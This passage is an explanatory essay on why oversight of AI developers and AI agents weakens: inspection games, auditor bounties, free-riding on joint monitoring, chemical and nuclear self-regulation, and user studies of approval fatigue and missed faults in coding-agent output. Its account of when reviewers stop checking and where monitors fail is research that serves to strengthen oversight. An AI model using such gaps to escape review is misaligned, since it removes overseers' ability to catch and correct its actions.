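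Larger rewards for catching violations can increase violations if the inspector sets a visible inspection rate first and firms respond to it. With 100 firms and the original numbers, assume that each violation also lowers the inspector's payoff by 1.5 through public criticism. If the inspector checks 9 firms, the expected fine is only 1.8, so every firm violates. The inspector earns 81 from nine catches after inspection costs but loses 150 to criticism, for a total of −69. If the inspector checks 11 firms, nobody violates and the only loss is the 11 spent on inspections, so the inspector prefers to deter violations. If the reward for a catch doubles to 20, nine catches bring in 171 after inspection costs, which exceeds the 150 lost to criticism. The inspector then does better by checking too few firms to deter violations.

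The people who fund an inspector may be unable to tell when the inspector checks less. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, consider a funder who sees only how many offenders the inspector catches. In their simplest example, the share of people who offend falls in a straight line from 100 percent with no monitoring to zero with complete monitoring. An inspector who detects 20 percent of offences faces 80 offenders per 100 people and catches 16, while one who detects 80 percent faces 20 offenders and also catches 16. The funder sees the same number in both cases, and lax monitoring takes the inspector less effort.

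The number caught peaks at 25, when the inspector detects half of all offences and half the population still offends. No payment based on the number of catches gives this inspector a reason to monitor more strictly than that. Doubling the fine does not help in this example, because the number caught then peaks at a detection rate of 25 percent, where half the population still offends.

Buechel and Muehlheusser get a different result for inspectors who care strongly about preventing crime. These inspectors monitor intensely without a bonus, and a bonus for catching offenders makes them monitor less, because they can earn it only if some people still offend. Many AI safety evaluators may be like this, in which case paying them for each violation they find would be a mistake.

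### Paying private AI auditors

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem for private regulators of AI companies, which the published version (Bova et al., 2024) calls auditors. In the model, AI companies race to bring a new ability to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. Every company has to use an auditor. A thorough auditor detects 60 percent of unsafe companies but earns 1 less than a lax one, which detects none. Companies can see whether their auditor is thorough before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when their auditor is thorough.

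The government cannot directly tell good auditors from bad ones, so it has to pay them by results. It could offer a *bounty incentive*, a payment for each unsafe company caught. Alternatively, it could offer a *vigilant incentive*, which it pays to every auditor and takes back from any who missed an unsafe company. The table shows what an auditor earns per company with a bounty of 3, an invented figure, and with a vigilant payment of 1.2, the figure in the model.

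| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: lax auditor | Vigilant: thorough auditor | Vigilant: lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.8 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With the bounty, a thorough auditor expects a profit of 0.8 when every company is unsafe, from a 60 percent chance of earning 3 minus a cost of 1. If half the companies become safe, the expected bounty falls to 0.9, which is less than the cost. Thorough auditors lose money once the share of unsafe companies drops below about 56 percent, long before violations are rare. They then become lax, and the companies that were safe only because of them become unsafe again.

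A bigger bounty would lower the break-even point, but it would not make the scheme work, because a thorough auditor never has anyone to catch when companies adjust to their auditor. Bova et al. used a bounty of 1.2, which would not cover the cost of thorough auditing even if every company were unsafe. Their simulations are therefore a weak test of bounties, though their argument about companies that adjust applies to a bounty of any size.

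The vigilant payment gives 0.2 to a thorough auditor whose presence keeps a company safe. A lax auditor lets the company become unsafe and loses the payment. In the simulations, adding a bounty weakened the payment's effect.

The last row of the table shows a problem even with vigilant payments. If companies would be safe anyway, a lax auditor misses nothing and keeps the full 1.2. Auditors then have an incentive to let their skills lapse, which does no harm until some company changes its behaviour. In Bova et al.'s simulations, auditors sometimes became complacent and unsafe behaviour returned. Vigilant payments also do little to attract thorough auditors into a market where every company is already unsafe (−0.57 in the first row).

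The incentive to audit thoroughly also depends on someone discovering the misses. In the model, the government always does. If it instead discovers a miss with probability m, a lax auditor loses the payment only that often, and a thorough audit is worth its extra cost of 1 only if the payment exceeds 1/m. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83 percent of misses. If it discovered one in five, it would have to pay more than 5, five times the extra cost of a thorough audit. An additional penalty for negligence, which Bova et al. also consider, could reduce the payment needed. In AI, a miss may be discovered only through an accident, a whistleblower or another company's research.

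Some schemes work like bounties unintentionally. Bova et al.'s example is a reputation system that ranks auditors by the unsafe behaviour they report, especially if a high ranking wins them contracts. An auditor who has kept ten companies safe would rank below one who exposed a scandal. Bova et al. make an exception for ordinary bug bounties, which companies offer to outsiders who find flaws in their software, because the company wants to hear about the flaws and nobody punishes it for having them.

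### Cheaper inspections with AI

AI could cut the cost of inspections by reading logs and documents that no human team could get through. In the basic game, halving the inspection cost k halves the violation rate, so AI monitoring could help when inspectors lose interest. But Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, show why a small amount of AI monitoring may achieve nothing.

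In their model the regulator commits to a detection technology, which removes the temptation to stop checking. But when the regulator detects and punishes harmful conduct, the firm can now pay to redesign it into a modified violation, which the regulator has to detect again. For instance, a developer punished for releasing a model before finishing its tests might call the next release a limited preview.

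The firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator recognises the violation and then stop, or keep redesigning indefinitely. Better monitoring can move a firm from endless redesign to stopping at the first detection, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, better monitoring gives the regulator more detected violations, more work and impressive enforcement statistics, but total harm may not fall.

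Firms can use AI too, and if it makes redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to reach the threshold. AI developers are likely to be better than most firms at using AI this way, and their regulators may be renting the developers' own models to keep up.

Jin and colleagues also find that false alarms matter as much as detection when humans have to review what the AI flags. False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose an AI monitor examines 10,000 actions, of which ten are violations. If it flags nine of those and 1 percent of the innocent actions, reviewers get about 109 cases, and 100 of them are false alarms. Doubling the number of actions examined would double the number of cases to review, but reviewers who were already at capacity would not confirm twice as many violations.

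### A market with a few large developers

In the inspection game, the fine is larger than the gain from a violation. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may well be smaller than that gain. A company with just enough revenue to fall under the law takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping a test brings a major release forward by a week, the gain could easily exceed the fine, and then the fine alone would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. Lawsuits, lost customers or several violations at once could make the real penalty much larger, but a regulator that relies on them has less control over deterrence than the regulator in the game.

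The model's inspector also has too many firms to check. But with six developers, inspecting 10 percent a year would mean roughly one inspection every 20 months across the industry, and a government can afford more than that. Illinois's annual audits will settle whether inspections happen, but not how thorough they are. An extra week of testing costs money and seems worthwhile only if it is likely to find something, so auditors have the same incentive to relax within each audit, which is much harder to control by statute.

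Bova et al. assume that companies can see the quality of their auditor. This fits the market well, because a developer gives evaluators access to its models and knows how many people they sent and how long they stayed. Their model has fifty AI companies, which fits less well. With about ten companies, the benefits of paying auditors were weaker, which is a reason for caution about using the scheme on a group as small as today's frontier developers.

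These models differ most from AI oversight in how far ahead firms look. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, each firm exists for only one period. Che and colleagues assume so many potential violators that none considers its own effect on the inspector's future suspicions. A large AI developer will face the same regulators for years, so it has good reason to consider that effect. It could comply fully through several audits in order to get lighter ones before an important release.

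Such a developer also knows its own audit history, which makes up much of what the regulator knows in a market this small. This is close to the case in which Che and colleagues found that an inspector's desire to collect data no longer deters anyone. A regulator could recover some of the advantage by gathering information that developers do not see, such as confidential reports from their staff, users and competitors.

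## Free-riding on the cost of monitoring

When regulators lose interest in checking, AI developers still have a reason to pay for checks themselves, because an accident at one company can bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules for all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company therefore benefits from good monitoring of the others, whether or not it helps pay for it.

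### Ten developers and one inspector

Suppose ten developers set up a joint body to inspect them all. Each pays $2 million a year, and all ten follow the safety rules. With full funding, the chance of a serious accident somewhere in the industry is 1 percent a year. Every $2 million missing from the budget raises that chance by half a percentage point. An accident costs each developer $200 million, whichever company causes it.

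One developer now stops paying for inspections but keeps following the rules. It saves $2 million a year. The chance of an accident rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, which costs the developer $1 million a year on average, so it still gains $1 million. The other nine developers lose a combined $9 million a year on average. If all ten reason the same way, the inspections end and the chance of an accident rises to 6 percent. Each developer then saves $2 million a year but loses an expected $10 million.

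A developer that follows the rules but stops paying its share of the cost of enforcing them is a second-order free-rider. This is harder to condemn than skipping a safety test, because the developer has a clean record and can truthfully tell the others that inspectors haven't found a violation in years.

### Punishing afterwards or paying in advance

Under *peer punishment*, group members punish a violator themselves, after the violation and at some loss to themselves. For example, a developer might stop sharing security research with a rival that skipped its tests, and the rival might then stop sharing its own. Under *pool punishment*, members pay in advance into a fund for punishing violators, much as taxpayers pay for a police force.

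Peer punishment is free as long as everyone complies, but then nobody can tell which members would be willing to punish. Pool punishment costs money every year, even with no violators, but it is easy to see who has paid.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) compared the two in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, using a model in which players copy whoever earns more. In their main example, random groups of five from a population of 100 can take part in a joint project. A participant may contribute 1 unit, which the project triples and divides among the other four. If all five contribute, each ends up with 2. A player who defects, giving nothing while the other four contribute, gets 3, so without punishment players earn more by defecting. If everyone defects, they all get 0. Players can also sit out and earn a guaranteed 1.

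A peer punisher pays 0.7 for each defector in the group, and each defector loses 0.7 for each punisher. A pool punisher pays 0.7 into the fund before the project starts. The fund then fines each defector 0.7 for every member who paid, and may also fine members who contributed to the project but not to the fund. The table shows what a player earns when the other four members are punishers of the same kind.

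| The player's behaviour | Peer punishment | Pool, non-payers go free | Pool, non-payers fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes and supports punishment | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but leaves punishment to others | 2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Contributes nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under peer punishment, players who would never punish anyone earn the same as the punishers, as long as there is nobody to punish. Players then have no reason to copy either type, so the share of each drifts at random. A single non-punisher in a population of 100 has a 1 percent chance of eventually replacing all the punishers. Everyone still contributes while this happens, so nothing visible changes. But once the punishers are gone, the next defector earns a payoff of 3 without being punished, and the others copy it until nobody contributes. Players then earn more by sitting out than by taking part, so most of them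 leave. Cooperation restarts when a few contributors happen to find each other and earn more than those sitting out.

Such collapses are uncommon in a large population. If players rarely experiment and always copy the higher earner, peer punishers dominate for a fraction (M + 2)/(M + 8) of the time, where M is the population size. That is 94 percent with 92 players but only 67 percent with ten, because random drift can remove all the punishers more easily in a small group.

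Pool punishment does much worse if non-payers are not punished. A player who skips the fund earns 2 instead of 1.3, so others deliberately copy the non-payers, and fund-payers dominate only one-seventh of the time. If the fund also fines non-payers, skipping the payment lowers a player's earnings from 1.3 to −0.8, and once the whole population pays, it keeps paying. Every player gives up 0.7 in every round to maintain this stability.

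Fining non-punishers doesn't help under peer punishment, because members who would refuse to punish can't be identified until someone defects, and by then there may be too few punishers left.

Sigmund and colleagues also found that defectors take over in the long run if players cannot sit out. This limits how far the model applies to AI. Players who sit out in the model get nothing from the project, but a developer outside an industry body would still benefit from the public trust the body creates. Jennifer Nash similarly observed that trade associations bring firms many benefits, such as lobbying, whether or not they join.

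### What happened when students had to pay

Several experiments have tested these predictions with people playing for real money. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) studied 20 groups of five. Players could put €0.50 into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. In some groups, players could only punish each other directly. In others, they could only pay €0.50 each for a "police", and in eight groups they could do both. For the first ten rounds of the main game, nobody punished players who didn't pay for the police. For the next fifteen, those players faced the same fine as players who gave nothing to the pot.

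Once that fine existed, pool punishment almost entirely replaced peer punishment in the eight groups with both options, and a majority paid for the police in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds. All groups played under the two rules in the same order, so experience may explain part of the change. In the groups that had only the police, average earnings fell by about a third when the fine for non-payers began, even though more players cooperated. Traulsen and colleagues calculated that these groups would have done better to abandon the police and punish each other directly.

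In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. Before each round, every student chose to join a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment fund, or to sit out. In nine groups, the fund fined only students who gave nothing to the common project. In the other nine, it also fined those who gave to the project but not to the fund.

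In both sets of groups, about a third of students chose the fund at the start. By the last round, that share had fallen to 19 percent where non-payers were not fined and risen to 63 percent where they were. Six of the nine groups with fines for non-payers settled on the fund, and none of the others did. Over the whole experiment, students contributed to the common project in 88.2 percent of decisions with those fines and 48.9 percent without them. When non-payers were not fined, students who had chosen the game with the fund paid into it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions.

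Peer punishment did better than the theory predicts. Three groups in each half of the experiment settled on it, although very few of their members punished anyone. In the groups where the fund fined non-payers, only 9 percent of decisions in the peer game were to punish, but this kept defection there to 16 percent. Members who punished earned less than those who contributed but did not punish. Unlike companies, the students could not retaliate against a punisher, so peer punishment probably worked better for them than it would in an industry.

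People may not choose the stronger system even when it would earn them more money. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 125 students in Kiel played in groups of five. They first tried two kinds of authority, one that fined both tax evaders and defectors and one that fined only defectors. Cooperation was 96.5 percent under the first and 61.4 percent under the second, and players earned €0.86 a round compared with €0.63.

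The students then chose an authority for the last 15 rounds. In 15 groups they voted once, and the majority's choice bound everyone. Twelve of these groups voted to fine evaders. In the other ten groups, each student could switch between the two authorities every round. Only two of those groups began with at least half their members under the stricter authority, although all ten had earned more under it. More students switched to it as the rounds went on, but the ten groups still averaged only €0.64 a round, against €0.86 in the groups that voted.

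In questionnaires, the students who could move freely said they had hoped everyone would play fair without an authority, but none of their groups did so for all 15 rounds. Hilbe told the Max Planck Society, in *Democracy pays*, that people will often accept rules, but "only if they know that these rules apply to everyone". The result of the vote also lasted for 15 rounds, which may have made students think further ahead, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of applying the rules to everyone.

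Fining non-payers made the students in Kiel richer and those in the earlier police experiment poorer, probably because the two authorities were paid for differently. In the police experiment, each supporter had to pay €0.50 no matter how many others paid. In Kiel, the supporters split a nearly fixed cost, so each owed only €0.15 when all five paid. A joint inspectorate for AI would be closer to the Kiel design, since its members could share one set of specialists and test equipment.

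In the experiments reported in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, groups with scarce resources for punishment cooperated well only if they punished members who didn't contribute to punishment before they punished defectors. When resources were plentiful, the order made no difference. A new AI inspectorate with a small budget might therefore do better to collect its fees before it pursues its first violation, though this could look petty.

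### The chemical industry's velvet glove

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with hardly any penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

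King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the government, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was and adjusted for the size and type of plant. Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they cut their relative emissions no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association looking only at its members' progress could have concluded the programme was working.

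The companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in ways that the data missed. If they found pollution hardest to cut, the comparison would make Responsible Care look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by predicting whether a company would join from conditions at its other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they still found no reduction from membership. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to plant size was 7 to 9 percent higher at members' plants.

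The association later tightened its checks by requiring outside certification for every member from 2005. If self-assessment had been the main weakness, performance should have improved. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants up to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect, but that difficulty doesn't apply to emissions.

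A possible explanation is that the original codes required companies to have programmes for reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. An outside certifier can confirm that such a programme exists while the plant pollutes as before. An audit of an AI developer could fail in the same way if the auditor confirmed that the company had a testing procedure but didn't check whether the tests could find problems.

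### The nuclear industry's iron fist

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its members pay in advance for inspections of one another's plants, as in pool punishment, and the inspection teams include staff from other utilities. The institute rates each plant, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure even if it never has an accident.

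The institute can also turn to a government regulator. According to King and Lenox, it had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

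The evidence for that success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries, nearly all firms tend to join such programmes at once, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The government also tightened its nuclear rules after Three Mile Island, so the institute cannot take all the credit for later improvements.

The institute's secrecy makes an independent assessment harder still. It keeps its plant evaluations confidential because, it argues, staff speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. Critics object that people who live near a reactor cannot find out how it scored. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to obtain safety reports that the institute had given it, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could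 withhold such reports. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the institute's inspectors have become more lenient. By contrast, researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care, but only because the law made chemical plants disclose their emissions.

Rees gave three reasons why the nuclear institute could work where Responsible Care struggled. It had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. Frontier AI has even fewer companies, but they compete fiercely. A developer that spends an extra week on safety checks could lose customers to a rival, which a utility did not have to worry about. The regulators overseeing AI developers are also much weaker than the commission, which can close a plant.

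### Pledges between rival developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer. In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. An unsafe winner may cause a disaster and lose everything.

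With these numbers, the developers earn more in total by working safely if the risk of disaster is above 33 percent, but competition still pushes each of them towards unsafe work if it is below 78 percent. Enforcement would help between these two levels. The lower limit is high because the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If it included harm to the public, safe work would be the better choice at much lower risks.

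Before the race, each developer can pledge to work safely, but the pledge binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks its pledge is slowed down as a penalty. One that refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but it gains no advantage over the pledgers, because most of them also work unsafely against a rival that has not pledged. Where enforcement helps, pledges backed by penalties reduce unsafe work more than penalties alone, especially if the punisher loses a lot by punishing. At low risks, developers can refuse the pledge and move fast. Han and colleagues count this as a benefit because a blanket penalty would hold back useful innovation.

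When developers enforce the pledges themselves, punishing a violator slows the punisher too. Some developers therefore pledge, work safely and leave the punishing to others. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers that pledge and then cheat survive in the model. In a second version, an outside institution does the punishing, which removes this problem, but the developers pay nothing for the institution. Han and colleagues leave its cost to future work, so they do not explain why anyone would keep paying for it after years without a broken pledge.

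The main arrangements among real developers do not settle this either. The White House accord of September 2026 does not require any company to pay for checks on a rival. When four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they asked it to support safety research, develop good practices and share information with governments and others, but not to inspect its members.

Developers have occasionally checked each other anyway. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each company used its own staff to test a rival's models, work that second-order free-riding tends to eliminate. But either company could decline to repeat this voluntary exercise without penalty.

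Each developer now decides for itself which voluntary schemes to join, much as the students in Kiel did when they could move freely. Meta, for example, stayed out of the EU's Code of Practice. A statute is more like the binding vote. Illinois's audits will be compulsory for large developers, including those that would rather leave the expense to others.

### Whether a few large companies would pay anyway

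Frontier AI may have so few companies, with so much to lose, that some would pay for monitoring whatever the others did. In the example of the ten developers, $2 million of monitoring lowers the risk of an accident by half a percentage point, so it is worth buying for any company that would lose more than $400 million from an accident. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose that much if a rival's accident lowered the developer's share price by just 0.04 percent.

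The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that in a small group, one member may value a shared benefit enough to bear most of its cost. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reports a laboratory experiment that supports him. One punisher was enough to enforce cooperation, and punishing cost some players less than others. Without discussing it, groups tended to leave punishment to the member for whom it cost least.

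It is less clear who should pay for monitoring when several companies are about the same size. In each group of five students in Kiel, one taxpayer was enough for the group to have an authority, but everyone preferred that somebody else pay. In theory, if evaders go unpunished, each student pays about 26 percent of the time, and nobody pays in 23 percent of rounds.

A large company would also buy less monitoring than the industry needs. Suppose the most useful inspections are already in place, and another $2 million would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $1 million to a developer with $1 billion at stake, so the developer would not spend the money, even though the reduction is worth $10 million to ten such developers together. The incentive is weaker still if an accident at a rival would send the rival's customers to a company that had avoided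 one.

Responsible Care is a real test of Olson's argument, and the result is discouraging. King and Lenox cite Du Pont as a company that depended so heavily on the industry's reputation that it had reason to join even if others took advantage. Large, well-known companies did join more often, as the argument predicts, but the programme had no measurable effect on its members' emissions. These companies shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. AI developers could likewise spend heavily on a joint safety body that improves the industry's image without inspecting anyone.

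A developer willing to pay for inspections of its rivals would still need them to open their systems to an inspector paid by a competitor. Antitrust law may also limit how far companies can punish one another, as it did in the chemical industry. King and Lenox suggest leaving the penalties to "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it. A government could pay such inspectors by charging every frontier developer a compulsory fee in proportion to its revenue. No developer could then save money by leaving the others to pay, though they could still lobby together for a lower fee.

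## How users and reviewers stop checking AI systems that usually behave

A compulsory fee could pay for inspectors, but it can't ensure that they check carefully. Much of the everyday checking of AI is also done by people who aren't inspectors, such as programmers who review the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by editing files and running commands. These people can stop checking even if nobody cuts a budget, and often no record shows it because they still click "approve".

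### Trust as checking less often

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. It models the interaction between users and AI developers as a repeated game. In each round, a user decides whether to use a developer's system and whether to pay to check it. A safe system costs the developer more to make, while an unsafe one brings a penalty. Some users adopt every system unchecked, some never adopt any, and some check every round and leave after a bad result. Trusting users start by checking every round, then check only occasionally after a run of good results. If one of those checks finds a problem, they go back to checking every round. Wary users stay away after a run of bad results and check only occasionally for improvement.

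Suppose a trusting user checks every round until three in a row have been good, then checks one round in ten. Over 100 rounds with a safe developer, the user makes 3 checks at the start and about 10 in the other 97 rounds, or about 13 in all. Bashir and colleagues' simulations use games of ten rounds, in which the user checks every fourth round after the first three, making about five checks per game.

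Users and developers copy whichever strategies pay best, and the market can settle into three long-run outcomes.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their systems | An unsafe system is worse for users than none |
| Developers are unsafe and everybody uses their systems | An unsafe system is still better for users than none, and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety |
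| Developers are safe and everybody uses their systems | The penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety |

The only good outcome is AI that is both safe and widely used, and Bashir and colleagues add that it must remain practical for users to check it occasionally. If unsafe AI harms its users and the penalty is high, the market can end up with either safe AI or no AI use, depending on where it starts. If the harm falls on other people, users have no reason to stop using unsafe AI, so the outcome to worry about is that it becomes widely used.

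In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the extra cost of safety, but developers still became safe when checks were cheap, because users dropped the unsafe ones. When a check cost an eighth of what a safe system was worth to the user, the market cycled, much as in the inspection game. Users stopped checking safe developers, developers cut corners, and wary users took over until safety recovered. At twice that cost, developers became unsafe and users eventually left. The outcome was better when users kept experimenting with different strategies, because even a small group of occasional checkers made it costly to be unsafe.

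Every developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe developer fails its first check, so the occasional checks that users make once they trust a developer never find anything. The model therefore leaves out developers who behave well until users trust them and then cut corners. A user who checks one round in ten would take ten unsafe rounds on average to catch such a developer, and more than twenty about 12 percent of the time.

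With the payoffs in these simulations, a developer would still lose out by turning unsafe early in a long relationship. It would earn 3.9 a round instead of 3.5, but only for about ten rounds before losing the customer. This deterrent depends on the user being free to leave and on the check revealing the fault.

### Paying a reviewer to stay attentive

Companies often hire people to check an AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, an effect they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

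Suppose a careful review of one AI output takes $1 worth of effort and always finds any error. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs one time in ten, a careful review raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to justify the effort. If the AI errs one time in a hundred, the bonus must be at least $100, and the reviewer collects it on nearly every output, including those the AI got right by itself.

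Suppose an undetected error costs the employer $500. With an error rate of 1 percent, a careful review saves $5 on average for $1 of effort. The review is worth doing, but the employer would have to pay about $100 to get it done.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that such bonuses must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Checking a random sample of the reviewer's work doesn't help, because the AI is nearly always right on the sample too. More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a perfect record, may slow the growth in pay but can't stop it.

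The result depends on strong assumptions. Reviewers in the model care only about money and effort, and the employer cannot fine them. A $100 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive as the $100 bonus at far lower cost, though few people would accept a job on those terms. Reviewers in the model also know exactly how often the AI errs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead examines workers who misjudge the AI's ability, which changes how hard they check.

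According to Knowledge at Wharton, a company facing this problem may hold off on using better AI, or drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures. It may even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

Reviewers can also lose the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models professionals who learn from the AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. They keep their skill only if they stay engaged in at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, they must stay engaged in at least 50 percent of cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and in at least 91 percent when it fails one time in a hundred. For radiologists, *The Institutional Window* puts the minimum above 90 percent, which would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

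### Overlooking what is rarely there

Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well below 1 percent of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks contain a real target.

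People miss rare targets only partly because they give up too soon. *No stone unturned* reports experiments in which people turned virtual cubes to look for a letter T on their sides. They missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they searched for just as long. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. Requiring reviewers to spend longer on each case would not necessarily prevent those misses.

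In a recent experiment with a coding agent, participants often missed faults in its code even though faults were common. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement, which participants could discover by reading the code or trying their own examples. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

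Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the fault, and they spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could easily reward people who miss faults.

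Seeing the agent fail may sharpen attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that position, and across the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop fits what a regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

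### Approving an agent's actions

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving any individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

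Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy with experience, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company also notes, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to their taste. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The figures don't measure how many interruptions prevented harm, or how much harm went unnoticed in the sessions that ran freely.

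Later figures give some support to the idea that users were moving their checks to where they are more useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39 percent of its plans. Most requests are for routine commands, while rejecting a bad plan can save hours of work.

Individual approvals had become a very weak safeguard. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and were asked partway through the session to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The company's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of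 session length.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than real users. People who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, which may explain some of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and in August 2026 it made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Still, manual approval would have to work several times better in real use than in the test to match the automated check.

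Replacing manual approval in this way looks more like a justified reduction in oversight than an erosion of it, because Anthropic compared the two methods first. The automated check will need retesting as AI systems change in ways that could defeat it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but users who have left everything else to the automated check will have had little practice at reviewing.

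### How organisations drift

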